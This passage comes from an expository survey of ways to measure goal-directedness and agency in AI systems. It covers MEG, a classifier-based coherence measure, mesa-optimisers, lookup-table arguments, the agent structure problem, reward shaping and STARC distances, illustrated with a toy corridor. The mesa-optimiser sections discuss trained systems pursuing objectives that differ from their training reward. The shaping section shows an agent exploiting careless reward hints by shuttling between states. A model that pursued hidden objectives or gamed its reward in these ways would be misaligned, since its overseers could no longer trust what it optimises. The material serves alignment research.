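The tester often doesn't know which utility function to try. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. For such cases they define MEG as the highest score achieved by any utility function in a chosen class. They search the class by representing the utility function as a small neural network and adjusting it together with β. The search can miss the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound on MEG.

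The CliffWorld search covered utility functions of the agent's position. For goals of one to four squares, the optimal policies scored 34.3, 32.1, 33.6 and 35.4, without the drop seen when the goal was known. The agent headed for the nearest goal squares even when the goal was wide, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behavior well. The search was incomplete, however. The true reward scored 37.8 for the one-square goal, so a complete search over functions of position should have found a score at least that high. With 10% random moves, the score for an unknown goal was 26.1, about eleven times the score for the environment's reward.

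This version of MEG comes closest to scoring the policy alone, because it doesn't use the reward that produced the policy. In the corridor, if the class contains every utility function of the machine's position, the always-right policy gets the maximum score because the arrival reward is in the class. The score is the same whether a designer trained the machine on the arrival reward, trained it on the button reward or installed the wire. However, the machine's presses can be worked out from its positions, so the always-left policy also gets the maximum, with a utility function that rewards staying in state 0.

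MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system's MEG score depends heavily on the class of utility functions being tested. If the tester leaves out the variable that the system is optimizing, the score will be misleadingly low. They conclude that a low score shows a lack of evidence for goals rather than a lack of goals. MEG also requires the tester to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of the system are not enough.

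### The coherence measure

Some goals explain a policy only because someone invented them to fit it. One way to avoid this problem is to ask how many reward functions a policy is optimal for, instead of how well the best one fits. Xu and Rivera do this with a measure of what they call goal-directedness. It grew out of an Astra Fellowship project mentored by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and was originally a measure of "coherence".

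They compare two ways of drawing a policy. In uniform policy sampling, or UPS, every policy that gives one definite action in each state is equally likely. In uniform reward sampling, or URS, one first draws a random reward between −1 and 1 for every possible step and then takes an optimal policy for the result. The score of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

A score above 1 means that the policy turns up more often when something has selected it for earning reward.

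Estimating the top of this fraction directly would take an enormous number of draws, because each policy is optimal for only a small share of reward functions. Xu and Rivera therefore turn the problem round with Bayes' theorem. They generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train a classifier to guess which method produced each one. If p is the probability the classifier gives to URS, then

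p = P(π | URS) / (P(π | URS) + P(π | UPS)), so G(π) = p / (1 − p)

A policy that the classifier attributes to URS with probability 0.8 thus scores 4.

A sparse variant, in which only some steps carry a reward, is meant to favour policies with simple goals and policies that look further ahead. The score is the policy's probability under sparse rewards divided by its probability under UPS, or under URS to isolate the effect of sparsity. Xu and Rivera also allow for nearly optimal policies, since few real systems are fully optimal.

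The corridor is small enough to work out the sparse score by hand. It has 16 policies, so the always-right policy has probability 1/16 under UPS. Suppose exactly one of the eight combinations of state and button has a reward, with both the combination and the reward (between −1 and 1) drawn at random, and ties between optimal policies are broken at random. With probability 1/16, the reward is positive and is for pressing right in state 3, which makes always right the only optimal policy. With probability 1/4, the reward is negative and is for pressing left in some state. Eight policies avoid that press and tie for best, so always right is chosen in an eighth of those cases. Its total probability is 1/16 + 1/32 = 3/32, which is 1.5 times its probability under UPS.

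| Button in states 0, 1, 2, 3 | Behaviour from state 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, right, right | goes to state 3 and stays | 1.5 |
| left, left, left, left | stays in state 0 | 1.5 |
| right, right, right, left | shuttles between states 2 and 3 | 2.5 |
| left, right, right, right | stays in state 0 | 0.5 |

The machines in the second and fourth rows both sit in state 0 forever. MEG can't distinguish them if they always start there, because it scores only the states that a policy visits. The coherence measure gives the fourth machine a lower score because it would move to the far end if it started in state 1, and no single destination explains both behaviors. This is an advantage of scoring the whole policy, though a tester would have to try the machine in every state to benefit from it.

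The third row is less reassuring. A machine that shuttles between states 2 and 3 scores higher than one that reaches state 3 and stays, because two different rewards make shuttling uniquely optimal, one for the step from state 2 to state 3 and one for the step back. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has suggested a check that gives the opposite ranking. It tests whether some set of values for the states explains the policy when all the reward lies in the distant future. The always-right policy passes this check, but shuttling fails because leaving state 3 when the machine could stay implies that state 2 is worth more, yet the only reason to be in state 2 is that it leads back to state 3.

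Xu and Rivera also argue, loosely, that short-sighted policies tend to score low because many policies share the same immediately rewarding action. The corridor is a counterexample. A one-step-greedy agent with the button reward always presses right, so it scores 1.5, the same as a far-sighted agent with the arrival reward.

### What the classifiers learned

Xu and Rivera first trained classifiers to distinguish optimal policies from random ones. They generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, in which every state had an action that left the system where it was. They solved half the environments for an optimal policy under sparse rewards and gave the other half random policies. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in one state indefinitely, followed by the number of states within one step of those it visited, and then how long it took to settle into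 a loop. Optimal policies tended to stay in one state less and keep more states within reach, which fits earlier theorems about optimal policies and power.

The method worked less well elsewhere. The classifiers could not reliably tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. When Xu and Rivera randomised the transition probabilities and drew 10,000 reward functions, almost every draw gave a different optimal policy, and no policy came up more than three times. If optimal policies are spread as evenly as random ones, G is close to 1 for all of them and gives little information about any of them.

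Xu and Rivera then moved to Taxi, a standard test environment in which a cab must pick up a passenger and take them to the right place. They trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, and classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. It was harder to establish what else the classifiers had learned. Policies that used a search algorithm to plan ahead scored about the same as the policies they started from, although Xu and Rivera had expected them to score higher. Policies trained on Taxi's normal reward scored higher after Xu and Rivera randomly replaced many of the actions that kept the cab in place.

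In the most damaging test, Xu and Rivera spoiled policies by changing 70 to 80 actions so that the cab got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated these policies about as goal-directed as the originals. The ratings also stayed the same when Xu and Rivera swapped every action except staying put for a different one. The classifiers seem to have been counting how often the cab stayed put. Xu and Rivera call the Taxi results inconclusive and point out that nobody has a set of policies with known goal-directedness to test a classifier against.

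These failures reflect problems with the classifiers more than with the definition, since G has an exact value in any small environment whether or not a classifier can find it. But the definition itself ranks shuttling above staying in the corridor, so a better classifier would not remove every odd result.

### Reward functions inside a score for policies

MEG and the coherence measure both use reward functions to score a policy. MEG uses the reward function that best predicts the policy, and the coherence measure counts how many reward functions would select it. Someone therefore has to decide which reward functions to consider and how to weight them, which brings back questions from the other side of the debate. The sparse variant, for instance, relies on sparsity, as Skalse's suggestion does, and has the same false positive, the reward for pressing left in state 0, so the always-left policy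 scores as high as the always-right policy.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, weights goals by their simplicity instead. As Xu and Rivera describe her measure, each goal gives a difference: the length of the shortest program that would achieve the goal at least as well as the policy does, minus the length of the goal's shortest description. The policy's score is the largest such difference. Kosoy also takes the maximum over the computers that could run the programs. A policy scores high if some goal is easy to state but hard to achieve as well as the policy does.

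This measure fits intuitions about the corridor fairly well. The policy of always pressing right should score close to zero, because "press right" is about as short as any description of a goal it could serve. The wire and the searching program get the same score, since the measure depends on the shortest program that produces the policy, not the one the machine runs. No algorithm can compute the length of that shortest program in general, so the measure can serve as a definition but not as a test.

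One can also score a reward function with a measure of policies, by finding the function's optimal policy and measuring how goal-directed that policy is towards the reward. MacDermott and colleagues did essentially this when they widened the goal in CliffWorld. By this method, the arrival reward and the button reward both score 2.08 on a run of three presses.

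## The case for the mechanism inside the system

In the original corridor, no score for the policy can distinguish the wire from the searching program. A score for the reward function can't either, since an engineer could build both for the same arrival reward. Anyone who thinks the difference matters has to look at the mechanism.

### Ngo's cognitive definition

Richard Ngo, who mentored the project behind the coherence measure, argues for a "cognitive" definition of agency over "behavioural" ones. He distinguishes what a system was designed or selected to do well from what the system itself wants. For example, insects help sustain complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, and they can do so without having that as a goal.

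Ngo complains that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, so describing a system as a utility maximiser rules out very little. He finds the intentional stance more informative, but thinks it works only for people who already know which goals a system is likely to have. They may know this about a chess program but not about a network with a trillion parameters. He adds that neither approach allows for a system that pursues a goal badly. MEG partly meets this objection because its model policies make mistakes, but it assumes that mistakes are rarer the more utility they lose. Ngo would examine how a clumsy system thinks to find out what it is trying to do.

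His own definition consists of six abilities:

| Ability | What a system with it does | How a system might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | understands that it is part of the world and affects it | its model of the world leaves itself out |
| Planning | considers many sequences of actions, including long ones | it considers only plans of a fixed form |
| Consequentialism | judges plans by the value of their outcomes | it follows rules about which actions to take |
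| Scale | takes account of distant and long-term effects | it cares only about small-scale events |
| Coherence | works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | its parts pursue conflicting goals |
| Flexibility | changes its plans as circumstances change | it repeats the same routine regardless |

Each ability is a matter of degree, and Ngo offers the list as a starting point. He thinks a calculator probably has none of them, while a GPS navigator is slightly consequentialist because it reroutes drivers around congestion. The wire has none either, but the searching program has at least a little planning and consequentialism.

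Ngo argues that scale depends on how an agent thinks about its goal as well as on the goal itself, which a reward function could capture. Ngo was replying to a commenter's example of an AI that turns the solar system into a computer to settle a famous mathematical conjecture. Someone who wants to put a cup on a table, for example, will just give up if this would first require world peace. Ngo also says that people don't order ten coffees to make it slightly more likely that one arrives.

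A reward function that gives 1 for getting a coffee, with no penalty for waste, would favour ordering ten. Ngo's coffee drinker may have exactly that goal and never think of pursuing it so thoroughly, so the reward function alone doesn't predict what they will do. This is a good argument against scoring the reward function, but a weaker one against scoring the policy, because ordering one coffee instead of ten is a difference in behaviour.

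### Internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower criterion, under which a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Skalse co-wrote the paper, although his later open problem is about preferences rather than search.

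Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" for a trained system that is itself an optimiser, with an objective that may differ from the training reward. This objective may also be more meaningful than one inferred from behaviour, because any object behaves optimally for some objective. A bottle cap, for example, is optimal for an objective that gives 1 for doing exactly what the cap does and 0 for anything else. But when a system chooses its actions by search, the objective it searches with helps cause its behaviour.

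In the corridor, the searching program is an optimiser and the wire isn't. The machine that stores action values is harder to classify. It picks the larger of two numbers, which fits a literal reading of the definition, but Hubinger and colleagues also hold that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimiser. An engineer could replace each pair of numbers with the name of the better button, which would remove the comparison without changing which buttons the machine presses. It seems odd for agenticity to depend on whether that comparison takes place. Search probably also comes in degrees, and comparing two stored numbers is close to the least a machine can do.

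Ngo finds the definition promising but doubts that "explicitly represented" is clear enough, since it is hard to say what a human brain explicitly represents, if anything. He also wants to distinguish planners from gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its parameters in small steps, because gradient descent searches but doesn't plan as a person does. A commenter answered that Ngo's list has the same problem, because a system that judges plans by their outcomes must represent their value somehow. Ngo conceded that he didn't know how much of an improvement his version was. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

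### Policies and running systems

Turner, who objects to calling trained policies agents, would happily call a computation agentic if it searched three moves ahead for the outcome with the most diamonds, but only once someone had discovered that it did. Researchers were calling policies agents by 1995, before deep learning, so the name can't reflect evidence about what modern training produces. Turner does lean towards thinking that reinforcement learning turns a network's existing abilities into the pursuit of goals. He just doesn't think this follows from the terminology. (He also argues, separately, that reward is not what trained systems optimise for.)

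One commenter thought it was a mistake to call a policy an agent, even when the policy involves planning. A policy is only a function from observations to actions. A system that runs the function repeatedly, with its inputs and outputs connected to an environment, might be an agent. The same applies to mechanisms, because the search program's source code doesn't plan anything until a computer runs it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction, using "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system with a certain internal architecture.

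An inspector then has to decide which parts belong to the system. AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and a tree search that examines where they lead. Another commenter pointed out that "the policy" could refer to the network alone or to the network and the search together. Someone who inspected only the network could miss the search, even though the search is ordinary, readable code.

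### Block's lookup table

Philosophers have long debated the same issue about intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. Programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person answers, it repeats the search using all three sentences, and so on.

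The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

One can build a similar table from a planner by recording the action it would choose after every sequence of observations it could receive within a time limit. The table then has the planner's policy, including its responses to situations that never arise, but it considers no plans. This is a stronger example than the wire, because moving the goal to the other end of the corridor exposes the wire, while no test within the time limit would distinguish the table from the planner.

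Block allows that Martians with a psychology quite different from ours could be intelligent. He claims only that some kinds of processing rule intelligence out. Likewise, one can deny that the table is an agent without a complete theory of which mechanisms make a system an agent.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disagrees about the table. He supposes that it is made by applying automatic transformations to a computer model of a mind, rather than by programmers thinking of every reply. Since the table is then an optimised version of the model, he argues that anyone who credits the model with mental states should credit the table with them too. The argument is less convincing for planning. If planning means considering possible actions before choosing one, all of it happened during the transformation, and the table does none.

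*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, locates the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. A more common answer is that the table could never exist. Block himself calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence has to cover every logically possible machine, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could build this one.

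That reply works against a definition but not a practical test. As McDermott reports, Copeland and Proudfoot argue that Turing needed his test to work only in the actual world. An inspector of AI systems is in the same position and can safely assume that no system in the laboratory contains 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries.

Dowe and Hájek would add a requirement that the program be of reasonable size. Block considers a similar requirement, that a system avoid explosive growth in computation. He points out that anyone who sets a condition on how a machine produces its behaviour has accepted his main claim, that the mechanism matters. He also doubts that such a condition is enough. A computer that simulated every particle in your body might behave as you do without any huge table, yet he thinks it would only be computing the paths of particles.

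### The agent structure problem

Still, perhaps only a few kinds of mechanism can make a compact system behave like an agent in many situations. *Agent structure problem* calls this idea a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Scott Garrabrant, another co-author of the mesa-optimiser paper, wrote a short post about it in 2019, and John Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it.

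Garrabrant doesn't regard a giant table as a direct counterexample, because producing one may require an agent-like system. In his longer version of the conjecture, the agent-like architecture may be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever brought the program to someone's attention. Block's programmers and the designer of the bottle cap fit this description. But this version is less useful to an inspector who wants to know whether the system itself plans, because the inspector learns only that something in its past did.

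Alex Altair and a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried in 2024 to give the idea a mathematical form. They imagine running every policy in every environment of some class, then keeping those that come within δ of ideal performance after t steps and whose programs have length at most n. The hoped-for theorem would say that each remaining policy π satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

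Here struct measures agent structure on a scale from 0, for something like a lookup table, to 1, for an ideal agent with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. The error ε should shrink towards zero as runs get longer and performance approaches the ideal.

The limit on length is there to exclude lookup tables. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* explains that a table grows with the number of entries, however efficiently someone encodes it, so a program that stores the table eventually becomes longer than one that computes the answers.

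Ruling out tables still leaves some programs that don't plan. Suppose someone can tell the corridor machine which state to reach. A table needs an entry for every pairing of a position with a different destination, which is 12 entries for four states and 999,000 for a thousand. A much shorter program presses right if the destination has a higher number than the current state, and left otherwise. It works in a corridor of any length and never looks ahead. With only one destination, the wire is simpler still. Altair gives the similar example of a program that solves any loop-free maze by following the left wall.

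The environments therefore have to be varied enough to defeat such tricks. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of why variety might favour search. Training can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies, and there are N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Training can spend f(x) bits on producing a system that does x bits of its own search whenever it runs. If training divides the remainder equally among the situations, each gets

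(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two kinds of situation, the best x is 1, and search raises the total for each kind from 50 bits to 50.5. With 100 kinds, the best x is 10, and search raises the total for each from 1 bit to 10. In this model, the gain from search grows with the number of kinds of situation, but Hubinger and colleagues admit that many of the model's assumptions are questionable. They also expect training that penalises long programs to favour search, and training that penalises long computations to discourage it.

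The agent structure problem is not yet stated precisely enough to prove. Altair's team specified what kind of mathematical object struct should be but didn't define it. They say a disproof, showing that a policy could perform robustly well with no agent structure, would be just as exciting as a proof.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned one of the three parts, a predictive model of its environment. The proof shows how to recover the model from the actions the agent takes under different goals. If the agent can achieve all goals of depth n, where deeper goals need more planning, the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial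 Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption and extends the result to less general agents.

The wire falls outside the theorem because its behavior doesn't depend on the goal. But a table with the right action for every state and goal would satisfy the conditions, and the same procedure would recover a model from it. The theorem therefore shows that a sufficiently capable policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the system uses a model to choose its actions.

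### Looking inside a network

Structure matters because tests cover only some situations. According to *Behavior versus structure*, agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, whereas agent-like structure implies that the behaviour will generalise. A real lookup table would eventually fail to match a planner, because it can't hold an entry for every possible input. A tester might never try an input that reveals the difference, but could still anticipate it by knowing the mechanism.

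This view is hard to apply because researchers have no agreed method for finding search or goals in a large network. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimiser, because researchers had limited ability to interpret networks and no general, precise definition of an optimiser. Arghal and colleagues have since trained probes that could read planned moves from a language model's activations, but on small grids where the researchers had set the goal and knew what to look for. A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use, so researchers need a further experiment to show that a plan guides the next move, such as altering the plan inside the network and checking whether the move changes.

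A method for detecting search would also need test cases with known answers. Engineers could supply some by designing networks to plan. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, which runs a tree search over its internal representation of the environment. A detector that worked on TreeQN might still miss search that another network had learned, since training could arrange the computation in a way no engineer would choose.

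## Whether reward functions with the same optimal policy should get the same score

On the original map, always right is the only optimal policy for both the arrival reward and the button reward. Anyone who scores the policy must give the two rewards the same score, whereas anyone who scores the reward function can tell them apart. Which position is right depends partly on when two reward functions count as the same. They can have:

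- the same optimal policies in one environment;
- the same policy ordering in one environment;
- the same policy ordering in every environment with those states and actions.

Each condition is stricter than the one before it, as three comparisons with the arrival reward show.

| Compared with the arrival reward | Same optimal policies on this map | Same ordering on this map | Same ordering on every map |
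|---|---|---|---|
| Button reward | yes | no | no |
| 1 for pressing right in state 2 or state 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Shaped reward | yes | yes | yes |

The shaped reward adds a term to the arrival reward, and it is a problem for most of the proposed criteria for an agentic reward function.

### Potential shaping

Designers often add hints to a reward, and careless hints change the task. Suppose a designer adds 2 to the arrival reward for every move to a higher-numbered state. A machine in state 2 can now earn 15.8 by shuttling between states 2 and 3, collecting the hint each time it returns to state 3, but only 12 by moving to state 3 and staying. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, if there is no discounting, designers can avoid this by making the hints around any closed loop add up to zero.

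Potential shaping extends this idea to discounted rewards. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Over an endless run, everything cancels except the first potential:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The return of every policy from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number both preserve the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other change may make a worse policy optimal.

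The shaped reward uses the potentials 8.1, 9, 10 and 10, which are the optimal returns from states 0 to 3 under the arrival reward. For example, pressing left in state 1 now gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71.

| State | Arrival reward, right | Arrival reward, left | Shaped reward, right | Shaped reward, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.9 |
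| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A one-step-greedy agent now presses right in every state. Under the arrival reward, an agent in state 0 had to search three moves ahead to find the best first move, and now it has to search only one. But the preferences between policies are the same. From state 0, the value of always pressing right has fallen from 8.1 to 0 and the value of always pressing left from 0 to −8.1, so the gap between them is still 8.1.

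The length of foresight measured this way is therefore not a property of the preferences that the reward function represents. Planning was still needed, because whoever chose these potentials had to solve the task first. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes shaping as a way to move reward earlier or later, and here it moves the whole loss from a mistake to the moment of the mistake. Shaping can also create a need for foresight. If state 0 has a potential of 2 and the other states have 0, the shaped version of the button reward gives −1 for right and −0.2 for left in state 0. A greedy agent would stay at the left end, although always going right is still the best policy.

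Reward density also fails this test. The arrival reward is nonzero for two of the eight combinations of state and button, and shaping raises that to four, the same number as for the button reward. The share of the optimal return lost to a slip fails too, because the optimal return under the shaped reward is zero and the share is therefore undefined.

Even the simplest sign of an instrumental goal, the rise in optimal return from state 0 to state 1, disappears under the shaped reward, because the optimal return is then 0 in every state. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves a related result, that shaping can reverse a preference between runs with different starting states. For instance, under the arrival reward, a run from state 3 that begins with one wrong press earns 9, while a perfect run from state 0 earns 8.1. Under the shaped reward, they earn −1 and 0. This doesn't affect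 the ordering of policies, since a machine chooses its actions and not its starting point, but it can change a measure that compares the optimal returns of different states.

Skalse's questions for the researchers he mentored anticipate the problem. As *Joar questions* records them, he thinks it reasonable for a definition of agenticity to ignore shaping and positive scaling, since neither affects any preference between policies in any environment. (Shaping can still affect learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that it has the same effect as giving a learner different initial estimates of the action values.)

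### The same ordering in one environment

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that two reward functions have the same policy ordering in a given environment if and only if one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number, in any order.

S′-redistribution changes the rewards for the possible next states while keeping their average the same. Suppose the floor were slippery, so that pressing right in state 2 reached state 3 only 80% of the time and otherwise left the machine where it was. A reward of 1 on arrival would then be worth the same as a reward of 0.8 for pressing right, whether or not the machine moved. S′-redistribution also allows any change to the reward for an impossible step, such as a jump from state 0 to state 3. The arrival reward and a reward of 1 for pressing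 right in state 2 or state 3 differ only on steps that are impossible on the original map, so they have the same ordering there.

The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weight on each step's reward is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that step. Two such sums can rank all policies the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant. In his doctoral thesis, Skalse (2025) then counts dimensions to show that the three changes account for every pair of reward functions related in this way.

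In the corridor, the condition depends only on four numbers, the losses from pressing left once in each state and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping doesn't change these losses, and scaling multiplies them all by the same factor. Any reward function for which all four are positive has always right as its only optimal policy. It also orders policies the same way as the arrival reward only if its losses are in the proportions 0.81 : 1.71 : 1.9 : 1, which are the penalties in the shaped reward. Under the button reward, the losses are equal.

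Unequal losses change the ranking of imperfect machines. Suppose one machine tosses a fair coin in state 0, another tosses one in state 2, and both press right everywhere else. The first machine does better under the arrival reward, with 7.4 against 6.8, but worse under the button reward, with 9.1 against 9.3. Skalse proves in his thesis that such a reversal exists for any two reward functions with different orderings, unless one of them gives every policy the same return.

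*ARMS* (2026), a paper on automatic reward shaping, proves that in an environment without randomness, two reward functions have the same optimal policies if they rank all trajectories the same way. This condition isn't necessary, because the arrival and button rewards have the same optimal policy but rank some trajectories differently. Shuttling between states 0 and 1 ties with staying in state 0 under the arrival reward but beats it under the button reward.

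### The same ordering in every environment

Now suppose someone rebuilds the corridor. On the second map, walls block the way right from state 1 and left from state 2, so those actions do nothing. Going left in state 0 now leads to state 3. The other moves are unchanged.

From state 0, the best plan under the arrival reward is to press left once, take the new link and then press right forever, for a return of 10. The same plan is best under the shaped reward, with a return of 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. Under the button reward, the best plan is still to press right every time, so the machine moves to state 1 and stays there, pressing against a wall and collecting a reward of 1 for each press.

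The potentials in the shaped reward are the right advice for the old map, but they can mislead a one-step-greedy agent on the second map. In state 0, the agent takes the new link, because left gives 1.9 and right gives 0. In state 1, however, right gives −0.9 and left gives −1.71, so the agent presses right and stays put forever, for a return of −9. Pressing left twice would have taken it to state 3, for a return of 0. To do well from state 1 on this map, the agent has to look two moves ahead.

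Shaping and scaling preserve the ordering of policies on every map, but other changes do too. Skalse and Abate give an example in which a machine that presses a certain button in a certain state might end up in either of two different states, x and y. One reward function gives a reward of 1 if the press leads to x and 0.5 if it leads to y. The other gives 0.5 for x and 1 for y. Both give 0 for every other step.

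No combination of shaping and scaling turns one of these reward functions into the other, yet they rank all policies the same way in any environment. Each policy's return is the discounted number of times it makes that press, multiplied by the average reward per press. That average may differ between the two functions, but it is positive under both if the press can lead to x or y, and zero under both if it can't. The example would work with any positive number other than 1 in place of 0.5. It would fail with zero, because in an environment where the press always leads to x, the press would earn a reward under one function but not the other.

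Under a stricter standard of sameness, two reward functions must rank all lotteries over trajectories that begin in the same state in the same way. Skalse's thesis shows that reward functions meet this standard exactly when they differ only by shaping and scaling. The reward functions in the counterexample fail it because they differ on whether a press followed by x is better than a press followed by y. No policy can act on that difference, because the environment determines where the press leads. In 2025 Skalse still listed as an open problem the exact condition under which two reward functions give the same ordering on every map.

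All these results assume a fixed discount. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* shows that reward functions that differ by shaping under one discount can order policies differently under another. For example, under the arrival reward, staying in state 0 and shuttling between states 0 and 1 both earn nothing at any discount. If the shaped reward's numbers stay the same but the discount changes to 0.5, staying earns −1.62 and shuttling earns −1.14 under the shaped reward.

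### Arguments about equal scores

The strongest reason to give the arrival reward and the button reward the same score is that perfectly trained machines do the same thing under both, with the same effects. If a score is meant to warn people about what a machine will do, it shouldn't depend on a difference that doesn't affect the machine's behaviour. But the argument depends on training being perfect and nobody changing the map.

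If training doesn't reach the optimal policy, the ranking of imperfect policies matters. A developer who could fix only one of the two coin-tossing habits would fix the one in state 2 under the arrival reward and the one in state 0 under the button reward. The two rewards therefore encourage different behavior, but it is less clear that they differ in agenticity, since the size of a loss also depends on how easily the agent can recover from a mistake in the corridor.

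The second map gives a better reason for different scores. Under the arrival reward, the best plan changes when the route to state 3 changes, whereas under the button reward it is the same on any map. Most people who call the arrival reward more agentic probably have something like this in mind. But a designer could object that nobody will rebuild this corridor, and a regulator might then care only about the map in use.

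None of this helps to separate the arrival reward from the shaped reward. Both give the same ordering of policies on every map, so a score that distinguishes them measures how the designer wrote the preferences down. The case for equal scores is much stronger for this pair than for the arrival and button rewards, where it rests on a shared optimal policy on a single map.

### Measuring how different two rewards are

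A yes-or-no test of sameness treats a tiny difference in ordering like a complete reversal. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances, each calculated in three steps, that measure how large the difference is.

First, they replace each reward function with a standard version, so that shaping and S′-redistribution make no difference. One way to do this is to choose any policy, work out its value V(s) from each state, and set

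c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where the average is over the possible next states S′. Second, they divide the result by a measure of its size, which removes the effect of scaling. Third, they measure the distance between the two results.

If the chosen policy always presses right, the first step turns the arrival reward into the shaped reward, and the button reward into 0 for right and −1 for left. When size and distance are both measured by Euclidean length, the arrival reward is at distance 0 from the shaped reward, 0.33 from the button reward, and 1.60 from the reward for pressing left in state 0, which was the false positive for sparsity. Opposite rewards are 2 apart on this scale.

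Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when two reward functions have the same policy ordering in the given environment. They also prove that a small distance limits the harm from using the wrong reward. Write J₁ and J₂ for expected return under the two rewards, and suppose that policy π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under the second. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

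where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards or policies. The left side is what someone who cares about the first reward could lose by switching from π₁ to π₂. A matching lower bound shows that a large distance always means a large loss for some pair of policies. Any other measure with both bounds can differ from these distances by no more than constant factors.

Skalse and colleagues tested the measure on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier measure that ignores the environment. However, estimates from samples can be poor. In Reacher, a continuous simulated task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.90, although the true distance was zero. The estimate for the reward's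 exact opposite was 1.71. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to noise that can only increase the estimate. The estimates therefore put the rewards in the right order but couldn't show that two of them were the same.

Kapelko proposes scoring a reward by its STARC distance from an ideal, which automatically makes the score invariant to shaping and redistribution. The participant's notes in *Joar questions* instead argue for invariance on the grounds that redistribution changes neither curiosity nor empowerment. That is true, but it shows only that redistributing another reward leaves the ideal unchanged, not that the redistributed reward keeps its score.

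### Ties and the constant reward

Suppose a machine gets a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does. Its return is always 10, so every policy is optimal, including the one that always chooses right.

The policy view can require the same score only for reward functions with the same set of optimal policies. If sharing one optimal policy were enough, all reward functions would have to get the same score, because each shares an optimal policy with the constant reward. The constant reward then belongs with the other reward functions that give every policy the same return, which Skalse calls trivial.

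A trivial reward contains nothing to pursue, so it is natural to give it a score of zero, as MEG does for any utility that the machine's decisions can't affect. But a machine trained on the constant reward still ends up with some policy. If that policy is always moving right, the machine behaves in the corridor exactly like one trained on the arrival reward, and a score based only on behaviour would be the same for both. The constant reward doesn't induce a definite policy unless one also specifies how the machine breaks ties.

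Near-ties cause a different problem, because a score that depends only on the optimal policy could jump when a designer makes a negligible change to the reward. Suppose the reward is 0 for pressing right, −1 for pressing left in states 1, 2 and 3, and −0.01 for pressing left in state 0. The only optimal policy is to always press right. If the −0.01 becomes +0.01, a machine that starts in state 0 does best by staying there forever. Yet the STARC distance between the two rewards is only about 0.01, and choosing the wrong one of these two behaviours lowers the return by just 0.1.

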